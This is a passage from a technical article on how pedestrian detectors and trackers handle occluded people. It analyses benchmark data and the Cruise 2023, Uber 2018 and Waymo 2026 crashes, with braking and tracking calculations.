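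These results provide little information about hidden people, because Feifel and colleagues defined three categories of occlusion but gave miss rates only for the foreground and background categories, which by definition contain clearly visible people. Someone who steps out from behind a van ten metres away is in neither of those two categories while mostly hidden, however dangerous the situation is.

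### Hidden people in the training data

One likely cause of the gap is that training images contain few heavily hidden people. More than 60% of the pedestrians in the Caltech dataset are fully visible. Gilroy and colleagues counted 1,669 fully visible people in the KITTI images they used, but only 236 who were partly occluded and 208 labelled "difficult to see".

Fewer than 30% of the pedestrians in CityPersons are fully visible, and about 44% fall outside the two occlusion patterns that roughly make up the "reasonable" subset. Zhang and colleagues trained their baseline detectors only on that subset, so the detectors never learned from the labels of the people who were hardest to see. Heavily hidden people also vary more in which parts of the body are visible. One person shows only a head and another only the left half of the body, so each pattern has few examples.

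More training examples seem to help. When Zhang and colleagues trained a detector on CityPersons before training it on Caltech, its log-average miss rate for heavily occluded people in Caltech fell from 68.3% to 57.7%. That is a drop of 10.6 points, although the paper also gives the gain as 8.6. For pedestrians in the "reasonable" subset, the rate fell by only 1.1 points. Zhang and colleagues credit the additional occluded people in CityPersons, but detection of small pedestrians also improved, so the dataset's greater overall variety may have contributed.

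"Ignore" labels can remove more examples. In pedestrian datasets, they often cover groups in which annotators couldn't tell individuals apart, so the detector learns nothing from a half-hidden person in such a group. The effect is worse if the training software treats the region as background, because the detector then learns that the visible heads and shoulders are not people. Avoiding ignore regions during training lowered Faster R-CNN's miss rate on Caltech by 1.3 points.

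Guessing the position of hidden feet also adds errors. Because the width of a CityPersons box scales with its height, a guess that makes the body 10% too tall makes the box's area 21% too large. A person with a true visibility ratio of 0.70 would then get a ratio of 0.58 and move from the reasonable subset to the heavy one. A network trained on such boxes would learn to place the bottom of the box too low.

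### Features from the car in front

The network's design also affects how well it detects partly hidden people. A two-stage detector converts the features inside each candidate box to a small grid, commonly 7 by 7 cells, and uses the whole grid to score the box. In the man's whole-body box, only the top two rows show him, so the other 35 of the 49 cells contain features of a parked car. The network could learn to rely on the top rows, but only with enough training examples of people hidden in this way.

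CSP and CenterNet instead look for the centre of each person's box and estimate the box's size from that point. The centre of the man's box lies on the car. CenterNet had the highest average precision for people up to 80% hidden among the seven detectors Gilroy and colleagues tested, although a hidden centre should be a serious handicap. The features at each point also carry information from a wide area around it, which may let the network locate the hidden centre from the visible head.

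A detector also has to estimate how far the hidden body extends, and it often does this well when it finds the person. In *Occlusion for Free*, the median predicted box had almost exactly the same height as the labelled one at every level of occlusion. For largely occluded people, 15% of the boxes were more than 10% too short, compared with 1% for visible people. These figures exclude the worst estimates because they cover only boxes that overlapped the labelled box enough to count as detections.

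### Parts, visible regions and artificial obstacles

One remedy is to score parts of the body separately. *An Objective Method for Pedestrian Occlusion Level Classification* (Gilroy, Glavin and colleagues, 2022) describes two designs that do this. One divides the box into 18 sections, in six rows of three, and calculates a confidence value for each. The other divides the person into five parts and estimates how visible each one is. Separate scoring keeps the features of the man's head from mixing with those of the car door, and the detector can give the hidden parts less weight.

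MGAN, a detector from 2019, uses a mask of the visible part of each person as an extra training target, which directs the network's attention away from the obstacle. Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested MGAN and other detectors on EuroCity Persons at a threshold of 0.25. The last column shows how much higher the miss rate was for people whose left ankle was hidden.

| Detector | Overall miss rate | Increase with a hidden ankle |
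|---|---|---|
| MGAN | 41.9% | 31.8 points |
| ALFNet | 34.1% | 28.7 points |
| CSP | 25.1% | 16.8 points |
| F2DNet | 11.4% | 11.7 points |
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.6% | 6.4 points |
| YOLOv12-S, general-purpose | 19.8% | 32.7 points |
| YOLOv12-S, fine-tuned on CityPersons | 22.9% | 20.9 points |

MGAN was designed for occlusion, yet it had one of the largest gaps. Cascade R-CNN, which has no special mechanism for hidden people, had the smallest gap, probably in part because its training data was much more varied. (PRNet, also designed for occluded pedestrians, has the worst score for heavy occlusion in the CityPersons table.) Comparing the gaps isn't entirely fair, because a threshold of 0.25 can be strict for one detector and lenient for another, and the miss rates don't account for false alarms.

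Fine-tuning YOLOv12-S on CityPersons narrowed the gap in miss rate between people with hidden ankles and people with visible ones by about 12 points, but it raised the overall miss rate. If about 39% of people had a hidden ankle, the average for all joints in the dataset, then the miss rate for these people fell only from about 40% to 36%, while the rate for everyone else rose from about 7% to 15%. At this threshold, most of the narrowing came from missing more people whose ankles were visible.

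Adding artificial obstacles to training images takes less work than labelling new ones. Software can blank out parts of the pedestrians while keeping their whole-body boxes, so the detector learns to recognise people from what remains. In *Occlusion for Free*, masking images with a grid raised average precision by 4.1 points on the hardest KITTI cases and by 0.9 overall. On CityPersons, a method that hides random patches raised the overall score by 0.1 points but lowered the score on hard cases by 0.4. The software masked people only when more than half of the body remained visible, so it never created an example as difficult as the man behind the car, and its grey patches look very little like a car bonnet.

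The same experiments included depth estimates and an attention module intended for partly hidden pedestrians. Adding depth from one model lowered average precision on the hard KITTI cases by 1.2 points, and the attention module lowered it by 5.5. The attention result comes from one training run of a small detector, so it is weak evidence against attention in general.

Those depth estimates were more useful for recognising which detections were partly hidden. The detector's box spans the whole body, so its height gives a reasonable estimate of how far away the person is. A depth estimate for the same box tends to measure the distance to the nearest surface, which may be the car in front. For one hidden pedestrian, the box height gave a distance of 20.8 metres and the depth map gave 13.6. In pairs of one heavily occluded and one visible person from KITTI, a score based on this disagreement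 correctly identified the occluded person about 91% of the time.

A car could slow down when it gets such a warning, but the method works only for people it has already detected, and it isn't ready for general use. On a recording made for the study with a low-mounted robot camera, it did no better than flagging the smallest boxes. The depth network also took about six seconds per image on a laptop processor.

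### What the benchmarks don't measure

A good score on one dataset may not carry over to another. Zhang and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on Caltech and tested it on CityPersons, where its log-average miss rate was 46.9%, compared with 12.8% for the same design trained on CityPersons. The gap was smaller when they tested on Caltech, where the detector trained on CityPersons had a rate of 21.2% and the one trained on Caltech had a rate of 10.3%.

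Hasan and colleagues trained pedestrian detectors on either Caltech or CityPersons, then tested them on Caltech. The miss rates of several specialised detectors were more than twice as high after training on CityPersons, while Cascade R-CNN, a general-purpose design, did about as well either way. The team suspects that researchers had tuned parts of the specialised designs, such as the sizes of their template boxes, to the popular benchmarks.

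The choice of training data can matter even more outside Europe and the United States. *Occlusion for Free* includes a test on 350 street images from Lagos, Nigeria. A detector trained on KITTI had an average precision of 88.1 on KITTI and 44.8 on the Lagos images, while the same design trained on CityPersons scored 71.5 on CityPersons and 73.6 on the Lagos images. Masking with a grid during training had helped on KITTI but lowered the KITTI-trained detector's Lagos score to 41.5, though the results varied between training runs. The Lagos images have no occlusion labels, and the cross-dataset scores of Zhang and colleagues cover only reasonable pedestrians, so none of these tests shows how well the detection of heavily hidden people transfers between datasets.

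The benchmark's use of boxes to measure visibility is another weakness. In *An Objective Method for Pedestrian Occlusion Level Classification*, Gilroy and colleagues instead estimate how much of the body's surface is visible. Their software locates 17 points on the body, such as the shoulders and knees, and checks which are visible. It then adds up the percentages assigned to the visible body parts between those points. The percentages are adapted from a rule doctors use to estimate the extent of burns. The head counts for 9%, the upper and lower torso for 18% each, and each lower leg for 9%.

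If a low wall hides both of a woman's lower legs, this method rates her as about 18% occluded. A box-based measure might give 25% or more, because the lower legs make up a quarter of her height but a smaller share of her body's surface. In 200 test images with artificial obstacles, the surface method's estimates were closer to the actual share of hidden pixels than the CityPersons ratio was. The method also counts parts hidden by the person's own body, such as the far arm in a side view.

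The labels depend on another neural network, though, and Gilroy and colleagues show that this network can fail on people whose outlines blend into the background. A benchmark that used the network without human checks could leave out some of the people who are also hardest to detect.

CityPersons gives people who are walking, running or standing the same label, so its labels alone aren't enough to calculate a separate miss rate for people standing still. Khoshkdahan and colleagues had to infer movement from the position of the legs, and by their rule 39% of the pedestrians in their data were probably standing. The rule can misclassify a walking person as standing, because the legs pass each other at every step.

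Video would better show whether detectors miss standing people more often than walking people. Caltech consists of video, and Cityscapes includes short sequences recorded around its labelled images, although the neighbouring frames have no labels. Researchers could follow each person through these frames and subtract the motion of the car carrying the camera to find out who was standing still. They could then compare the miss rates for standing and walking people with the same visibility ratio and at the same distance from the camera.

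## People lost after being seen: the San Francisco and Tempe crashes

In San Francisco in 2023 and in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, a self-driving car hit a woman it had detected several seconds earlier. The San Francisco car's tracker lost the woman after another car struck her. The Tempe car's software kept discarding its record of where the woman had been, so it couldn't predict where she was going.

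### San Francisco, 2 October 2023

At 9:29 p.m., an empty robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was waiting at a red light next to a Nissan with a human driver, which was in the lane to its left. The light turned green and both cars entered the intersection. On the far side, a woman stepped into the crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her without braking and threw her in front of the robotaxi, which ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her. She survived with serious injuries.

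Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes of the crash and filed a redacted version of the analysis with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines in that analysis with those in a law firm's report on the crash. The times in this table count back from the robotaxi's first contact with the woman.

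| Seconds before contact | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| 38.3 | The software starts tracking her as a pedestrian | – |
| 7.9 | She steps into the crosswalk | 9 km/h |
| 5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 22 km/h |
| 4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane | 24 km/h |
| 2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h | 28 km/h |
| 2.0 | Continuous tracking ends | 28 km/h |
| 1.17 | She separates from the Nissan | 29 km/h |
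| 0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane | 30 km/h |
| 0.3 | The software labels her a pedestrian for the last time | 31 km/h |
| 0.25 | The software orders braking and steering | 31 km/h |
| 0 | The front bumper touches her | 30 km/h |

Until the Nissan hit her, the robotaxi's detector and tracker had worked well, following her along the pavement, across another street and into the crosswalk. At 4.8 seconds, the software's predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. But the planning software compared each path only with the robotaxi's own route, so it didn't check whether she and the Nissan might collide.

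After the impact, the Nissan carried her on its bonnet and then its roof for about 1.7 seconds, while the robotaxi's tracking of her became intermittent. A person tumbling over a moving car looks very little like the pedestrians in most training data, and the two shapes may be hard to separate in lidar data. Either problem could explain the gaps in tracking, but the public version of Exponent's report is too heavily redacted to show whether one did. Koopman writes that the sensors still provided information showing her, so he doesn't accept that she was simply out of view.

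When the pedestrian landed in the robotaxi's lane, the car was 6.55 metres from the point of impact. Exponent calculated that a braking command at that moment would have avoided contact. The command came about half a second later, and the car had slowed by less than 1 km/h when it hit her.

That half second mattered a great deal. Stopping from 30 km/h in 6.55 metres requires an average deceleration of about 5.2 metres per second squared, ignoring any delay in the brakes. If the car had started braking that hard 0.2 seconds later, it would have hit her at roughly 15 km/h. Exponent didn't estimate how much an intermediate delay would have reduced the impact, so the 15 km/h figure is only a rough guide.

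The software finally braked because it detected "occupied space" ahead, meaning something was in the way, whatever it was. Detecting occupied space is a useful fallback when a person detector fails. Here the software responded too late to avoid the collision, though Koopman counts the fallback among the things that went right.

### The area hidden by the car's own body

Just before contact, the robotaxi's body hid most of the woman from its lidars. She was lying face down, and only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, was still in view.

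Suppose a lidar sits at a height $h$ of 1.9 metres, a distance $L$ of 2 metres behind the front of the car, and the front edge of the bonnet is at a height $b$ of 0.9 metres. (These are round numbers for illustration, not Cruise's measurements.) At a distance $x$ ahead of the car, the bonnet hides everything below the height

$$y(x)=b-x\,\frac{h-b}{L}=0.9-0.5x$$

The blind area reaches 1.8 metres in front of the car. Someone lying on the road whose body is 0.3 metres high is completely hidden within 1.2 metres of the car, while an adult standing against the bumper would still be visible from about the waist up. The blind area is therefore most dangerous for people who have already fallen, and collisions tend to knock people down.

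At 30 km/h, a car covers those 1.2 metres in about 0.14 seconds. The car's body helps explain why the software didn't recover her position in time for its next decision. It can't explain why the software first lost her, because the robotaxi's tracking had become intermittent well before those 1.2 metres.

When the collision sensors detected the impact, the software used tracking data from just before it to determine which side of the car had been hit. Those data didn't match the woman's real position, so the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it.

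After a frontal collision of this kind, the car should have made an emergency stop. The software instead used its less severe response to a side collision, which was to pull over into the outermost lane. The robotaxi was already in that lane, but its map showed the lane's edge in the wrong place, so the software searched for somewhere else to stop. About 0.05 seconds after stopping, the car moved off again with the woman underneath.

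Recognising her as a person would not have changed this response. According to Exponent, the collision software treats every object that isn't a motor vehicle as a possible pedestrian, including objects it can't identify. The error that mattered was in the estimate of her position, so better labels from the person detector would have helped only if they had also led to a more accurate track.

The robotaxi dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) and reached 12 km/h. Her feet and lower legs stayed in view of a wide-angle camera on its left side throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them, so this part of the crash was a failure to use available evidence as well as a problem of occlusion.

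The car stopped because of a fault check on its wheels. The Autopian's *Internal Report Shows Cruise Didn't Think Its Robotaxi Dragging A Pedestrian Was* (2024) quotes the law firm's report, which says the left rear wheel was turning on the woman's leg at a different speed from the others. The software treated this as a failed wheel-speed sensor. Without that check, the car could have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres) in search of a place to stop.

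The Autopian reproduces answers that Cruise prepared for journalists, including the claim that the car "detected the pedestrian at all times". Exponent's findings don't support this, since they indicate that the car tracked her only intermittently before the impact and detected her legs only briefly afterwards. Even if some sensor had registered her in every frame, the software would still have needed to connect those readings to one person in one place.

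### Would an attentive driver have done better?

In comparing the robotaxi with a reasonable human driver, Exponent assumed that the driver would take 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake to a stop. That adds up to between 3.1 and 4.2 seconds, but the robotaxi hit the woman only 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did. A driver who reacted only when she landed in the lane would have had 0.78 seconds and needed at least 2.2. On these figures, a human driver would probably have hit her too.

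The comparison depends on when the driver starts to react. A driver who slowed down on seeing a woman stranded in the next lane with a car heading for her would have had 4.7 seconds. This is slightly more than Exponent's slowest estimate. Exponent accepts that some drivers would have braked only when the Nissan hit her, and that others might not have noticed because of glare or the pillar beside the windscreen.

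Exponent also suggests that the robotaxi might not have avoided her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation that braking 0.78 seconds before contact would have been early enough. A car travelling at 28 km/h stops in about 2 seconds at a moderate deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, and the robotaxi had 2.9 seconds.

Exponent concludes that an alert driver would have known there had been an impact and, unlike the robotaxi, would not have driven on without investigating.

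Koopman thinks the car should have treated the situation as dangerous much earlier. While the woman was crossing its lane, the robotaxi more than doubled its speed because it predicted that she would have left the lane by the time it arrived. The prediction was correct, but the extra speed left less time to respond when something unexpected happened. California law also requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

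Koopman also objects that Exponent's standard of comparison shifts. Exponent accepts acceleration towards a pedestrian on the grounds that a machine can predict her path confidently, then excuses the late response because a human couldn't have reacted in time. In Koopman's view, the software behaved as if it had forgotten a pedestrian whom a car had just hit a few feet away. He argues that the software should at least have asked a remote operator before moving again. Operators connected within five seconds, but the self-driving car was already pulling over.

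Both accounts rely mainly on material from Cruise. Exponent worked from the company's data and documents, and Koopman from the two reports Cruise commissioned. He advises readers to assume those reports present the company in the most favourable light. The recorded times are probably reliable, because Exponent checked video and sensor data frame by frame, but the explanations for the lost track are harder to verify.

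### What the recall changed

Cruise recalled the software on all 950 of its driverless systems. According to its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the defect could affect the car's response after it hit a pedestrian who was low on the ground. Using its own driving records and simulations, Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The range is wide because the circumstances were rare.

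Cruise's remedy was an update to the collision-detection software. Cruise says that with the update, the robotaxi would have remained stationary after its first stop. That would have kept it from dragging the woman, but Cruise does not claim in the recall report that the update would have kept the system tracking her or prevented the first contact.

Cruise's safety and engineering teams had earlier asked whether to ground the fleet until they could improve detection of people close to or under the car. According to the law firm's account, quoted in The Autopian, two executives judged the data insufficient to justify this, and the chief executive called the crash an "edge case". Cruise paused its driverless fleet on 26 October, two days after California suspended its permits.

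### Tempe, 18 March 2018

WUNC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) reports that a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was 49. She was walking a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe at about ten at night, away from any crosswalk. Nothing hid her from the sensors, and street lights lit the road. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system.

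The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the Tempe crash from the car's recorded data. The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 71 km/h. It reported no sensor failures. It could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", meaning unknown, but it never labelled her a pedestrian.

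According to the NTSB, Uber's software predicted an object's path from its tracking history, which listed the places where the system had already detected it, and from a "goal" based on the object's label. For example, the software generally expected a vehicle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane.

Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier history. One position isn't enough to calculate a speed, so the newly labelled object had no measured movement. The label "other" made this worse because it came with no goal, so the software assumed that the object would stay where it was and ignored it as an obstacle unless it was directly in the car's path.

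| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
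| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software did use some history at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, but its label for her had stayed the same for only 0.3 and 0.1 seconds. It combined those few readings with the goal it assigned to a vehicle or a bicycle, and predicted that she would move along the road when she was actually crossing it.

The NTSB's description of the road suggests that she walked roughly 9 metres sideways between the first detection and the impact, or about 1.6 metres a second. If she walked at a steady pace, her positions at 5.2 and 4.2 seconds before impact were about 1.6 metres apart. Extending that movement by another 4.2 seconds would have put her in the car's lane just as the car arrived. Connecting the two positions would have been enough to predict this, but the software had classified her as "other" at the first and as a "vehicle" at the second, so it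 treated them separately.

There was still plenty of time to stop. At 3.9 seconds, the car was 74 metres from the point of impact and travelling at 20 metres a second. The deceleration needed to stop in that distance is

$$a=\frac{v^2}{2d}=\frac{20^2}{2\times74}\approx2.7\ \text{m/s}^2$$

Uber's software allowed up to 7. By 1.2 seconds, with about 22 metres left, the car would have needed around 8.5.

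At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software now placed her partly in the car's lane but still treated her as stationary, so it planned to steer past her on the right. But she was walking from left to right, into the car's planned path. Three tenths of a second later, steering around her was no longer possible.

The system then treated the situation as an emergency and suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. The human operator was supposed to take over, but she had been looking down and, according to her phone records, was streaming a television show. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 63 km/h.

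Even without the one-second delay, the system could have done little at that point. It could increase its braking by at most 5 metres per second squared each second, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum of 7 metres per second squared, and only 1.2 seconds remained. The software was also designed not to brake hard just to make an unavoidable crash less severe.

This crash most closely matches misjudged movement, one of the four failures described earlier. The system kept detecting an object until the crash, so more training images of hidden or motionless people would not have fixed the problem. More images of people pushing bicycles might have kept the label from changing, which would have preserved the object's tracking history, but the software would still have been vulnerable to the next object it couldn't classify.

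Uber later changed the software so that it kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed. The company also removed the one-second delay and allowed emergency braking to reduce the severity of a crash. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes a simulation in which Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through the new version. The company said the software identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 metres away, predicted that she would cross the car's path, and began controlled braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact.

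The result is plausible, given how much time the car had. But Uber ran the simulation itself, and the new version included other changes. The new version also labelled her correctly from early on, so the simulation can't show how much the preserved history would have helped by itself.

### What a tracker should do when detections stop

A detector can stop detecting a person who is still in the scene. The tracker then has to keep the person's track, predict where they are, and treat that prediction as less certain as time passes. Many trackers use a Kalman filter to make the prediction and update its uncertainty. The filter stores an estimate of an object's position and speed, along with the likely error in each.

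In its simplest form, for someone who was last detected at position $x_0$ moving at speed $v_0$, the predicted position and its uncertainty after $t$ seconds are

$$\hat{x}(t)=x_0+v_0t,\qquad \sigma(t)=\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_v^2t^2}$$

Here $\sigma_x$ is the typical error in the last position and $\sigma_v$ is the typical error in the speed. If these are 0.2 metres and 0.5 metres per second, the uncertainty is about 0.5 metres after one second, 1 metre after two and 5 metres after ten. A new detection near the predicted position reduces the uncertainty.

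The formula assumes that the person keeps moving at about the same speed, which is reasonable for someone who walks behind a lorry but not for someone a car has just hit. The woman in San Francisco was moving at about 1.2 metres a second when the Nissan struck her at 9.7. A well-designed tracker would have raised $\sigma_v$ sharply at that moment, because she could now move several metres in any of several directions within a second. The uncertain area would then have included the robotaxi's lane, giving the robotaxi a reason to brake long before she landed there.

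A change of label doesn't mean that the object has moved. If a lidar system detects a "vehicle" and a tenth of a second later a "bicycle" in nearly the same place, the two are most likely the same object. The tracker should keep the object's position and speed and change only its label.

### Deleting a track too early or too late

Say a car is travelling at 10 metres a second (36 km/h) towards a lorry that has stopped in the next lane. A woman is crossing the road at 1.5 metres a second. She passes behind the lorry when the car is 30 metres from her path, and the lorry hides her for two seconds while she walks 3 metres.

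Suppose the tracker leaves her out of its output while she is hidden and deletes her track after one second, as ByteTrack would at 30 frames a second. The planning software then doesn't slow the car for her. When she reappears, the car is 10 metres away. If the tracker needs 0.3 seconds to establish a new track, 7 metres remain, and the car has to decelerate at more than 7 metres per second squared to stop before reaching her, even if the brakes act instantly.

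If the tracker instead keeps her in its output, the planning software can account for her emerging. Gentle braking at 2 metres per second squared, starting the moment she disappears, would stop the car 5 metres short of her path.

She might turn round behind the lorry and walk away unseen. A tracker that keeps her track for ten seconds would predict that she is 15 metres further along her original path, with a standard deviation of 5 metres. If it accepts any detection within two standard deviations, it could match her track to a man standing at a bus stop 6 metres from that point. The software would then attach her history to him and might briefly predict that he was about to walk into the road. A tracker that kept her predicted position behind the lorry would avoid this mistake, but the car might then wait for someone who has gone.

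No fixed time limit works well for both cases. A better rule takes into account whether the sensors could have detected the person at all. If $p$ is the probability that she is still there and $P_D$ is the chance of detecting her in one frame if she is, then after a frame with no detection the probability becomes

$$p'=\frac{p\,(1-P_D)}{1-p\,P_D}$$

When she is in clear view, $P_D$ might be 0.9. If the probability that she is there starts at 0.95, one frame without a detection lowers it to 0.66, a second to 0.16 and a third to 0.02, so the tracker can soon delete the track. When she is behind the lorry, $P_D$ is zero and the probability stays at 0.95 however many frames pass. In practice it should fall slowly, since she may leave by a route the sensors can't see.

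Misses tend to come in runs, so three in a row are weaker evidence that the road is empty than this calculation suggests. The software can allow for this by using a lower $P_D$ for people who are crouching, lying down or partly hidden.

The same rule is useful for the area hidden by the car's own body, where the designers can set $P_D$ to zero. If a person's track ends at the front bumper, the lack of further detections is then no evidence that the person has left. The car should stay where it is until a camera with a view of the area shows that it is clear, or someone at the scene confirms it.

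This requires an existing track, so it can't help with someone the sensors have never detected, such as a child who hasn't yet come out from behind a parked car.

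## A child behind a parked car: the Santa Monica collision of January 2026

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had run into the road from behind a tall SUV, and she had minor injuries. Waymo says its software detected her as soon as she began to emerge. No detector could have found her while the SUV hid her completely, so a car's speed when passing a vehicle that could hide a child matters at least as much as its ability to detect children.

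### The school run on 24th Street

The most detailed public account is NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), which draws on video from a school security camera and from the car. The Waymo car, an empty Jaguar I-Pace, had just let a passenger out in front of the school. It turned left into 24th Street and drove north at 17 mph (27 km/h), past five vehicles queuing in the opposite lane for a stop sign. The girl got out of the last vehicle in the queue on its kerb side, moved towards its front and crossed quickly between it and the Chevrolet Suburban ahead. The Waymo car braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the far kerb.

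The car was travelling at under 6 mph (10 km/h) when it hit the child, according to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026). Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) reports that police said she had entered the road outside a crosswalk and away from the crossing guard on duty. The car stopped almost at once and stayed there until a remote worker directed it to the kerb, so it did not drag her, unlike the car in the San Francisco collision.

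Many news reports say she ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. That wording comes from the notice that NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, issued when it opened its investigation. According to the NTSB, the SUV was waiting in a queue. Waymo's crash report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), also describes vehicles stopped in the opposing lane. The difference matters a little because children are likely to be getting out of a line of cars outside a school at half past eight in the morning.

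NHTSA opened its investigation on 28 January. It is examining whether the car was appropriately cautious near a school at drop-off time, whether it kept to the posted speed limits, and how it behaved after the impact. Later in 2026, the agency began a separate inquiry into Waymo cars passing stopped school buses. The Straits Times' report on that inquiry, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, mentioned the January investigation but did not report an outcome. The NTSB is also investigating and had not determined a probable cause when it published its preliminary account in March.

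Newton writes in *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* that the NTSB found that the software detected the child and that the car did not behave recklessly. The NTSB's published account contains neither finding. It confirms that the car braked but does not give a detection time or impact speed.

### How quickly the car reacted

Waymo says the car detected the girl "immediately", which could mean a twentieth of a second or half a second. The point of contact gives a rough estimate of the delay. The queue was on the car's left and the girl reached its right headlight, so she had crossed most of the car's width. If the car's path was 1 metre from the side of the Suburban and she ran at 3 metres a second, she would have covered about 2.7 metres in the open in 0.9 seconds. Braking from 17 to 6 mph at 8 metres per second squared, a hard stop on a dry road, takes 0.6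 seconds. That leaves 0.3 seconds for the software to detect her and for the brakes to start working.

A delay of 0.3 seconds would be fast, and it fits Waymo's description. But the estimate depends heavily on how fast she was moving. At 2 metres a second, the same calculation gives a delay of about 0.75 seconds, which is too long to call immediate.

A car that has slowed to 6 mph and is still braking at this rate needs another 45 centimetres to stop. If the brakes had come on 0.06 seconds earlier, about two frames of video, the car would have stopped just short of her. Slightly faster detection might therefore have prevented the contact, even if the detection was already quick by ordinary standards.

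The existing evidence should show when the girl first became visible, when the software detected her and when it sent the command to brake. NHTSA's requests to Waymo, reproduced in the company's reply, include video from the 30 seconds before contact, synchronised with the paths the software predicted for other road users and the path it planned for the car.

### The human driver in Waymo's model

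Waymo also says that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph (23 km/h). An impact at 14 mph involves more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph. Waymo doesn't name the model in its statement, but it is very probably NIEON, which stands for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company uses NIEON as a standard for its software.

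NIEON simulates a driver who responds to somebody else's surprising action. The driver's reaction is hard to time because real conflicts often have no clear starting moment. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) explains the approach behind NIEON's response times, which are measured from the first evidence that contradicts what the driver expected. The driver responds as more of that evidence builds up. The model then calculates what happens if the driver only brakes, swerves left or swerves right, and keeps the best of the three results.

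This is generous to the human in some ways, because a real driver has to choose one manoeuvre without knowing how the others would turn out. The simulated driver also never glances at a phone or a mirror, and Kusano and colleagues say that no human driver performs at this level all the time. They cite a 2022 study in which Scanlon and colleagues put the model in place of the responding driver in reconstructed fatal crashes. The model prevented 84% of the serious injury risk.

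The model is much less informative about what a driver does before the surprise. Waymo appears to compare how well the car and a human driver would react from the same place and the same speed, 17 mph. The comparison doesn't include a driver who would have been going more slowly, at 12 mph.

Nobody independent seems to have checked the 14 mph figure. Peer review covered the method but not this use of it, and Kusano and colleagues, who all worked for Waymo, note that applying the model to some scenarios takes expert judgement. The Robot Report called the figure difficult to verify because Waymo had not released a video. To check it, an outsider would also need the response time that the model assigned to the driver. The 6 mph speed listed in the crash report filed with NHTSA also comes from Waymo, which wrote the report.

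### What a quarter of a second is worth

Simple arithmetic shows what the claim amounts to. If a car approaches at speed $v_0$, is a distance $D$ from the child when she emerges, and brakes at a steady rate $a$ after a delay $t$, its impact speed $v_i$ follows from

$$v_i^2=v_0^2-2a\,(D-v_0t)$$

as long as the right-hand side is positive. If it is zero or less, the car stops in time.

With $a$ at 8 metres per second squared, slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 3.16 metres, and slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes 1.16 metres. If the software and the modelled human driver started from the same point at the same speed, the software therefore braked for 2.0 metres more. A car at 17 mph, or 7.6 metres a second, covers that distance in 0.26 seconds. The whole claimed advantage therefore amounts to braking about that much earlier, or less if the modelled human also braked more gently.

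If the car's delay was 0.3 seconds, as in the earlier example, the car was 5.4 metres away when the girl emerged, and the human's delay was 0.56 seconds. The table shows what a lower approach speed would have done with that distance and both delays unchanged.

| Approach speed | Software (0.30 s delay) | Human model (0.56 s delay) |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | Hits her at 6 mph | Hits her at 14 mph |
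| 16 mph | Stops 0.1 m short | Hits her at 12 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops 0.6 m short | Hits her at 10 mph |
| 12 mph | Stops 2.0 m short | Stops 0.6 m short |
| 10 mph | Stops 2.8 m short | Stops 1.7 m short |

On these figures, a human driver initially travelling below about 13 mph would avoid hitting the girl, despite reacting more slowly than the software, which hits her from an initial speed of 17 mph.

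The software's result at 15 mph holds whatever the delay or deceleration. Braking distance depends on the difference between the squares of the starting and final speeds. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph gives 17² − 6² = 253, while stopping from 15 mph gives 15² = 225, so the car could have stopped from 15 mph with some room to spare. This assumes steady braking and relies on Waymo's rounded speeds, and the margin is thin enough that both assumptions matter.

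The human delay in the table is also very short. Exponent, the consultancy that analysed the San Francisco crash, allowed a driver 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the Santa Monica crash happened in clear daylight and NIEON measures reaction time from a different starting point. But at 17 mph a car covers 5.4 metres in 0.7 seconds, and a driver who took longer than that to react would have hit the girl before braking.

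### Would a careful driver already have slowed down?

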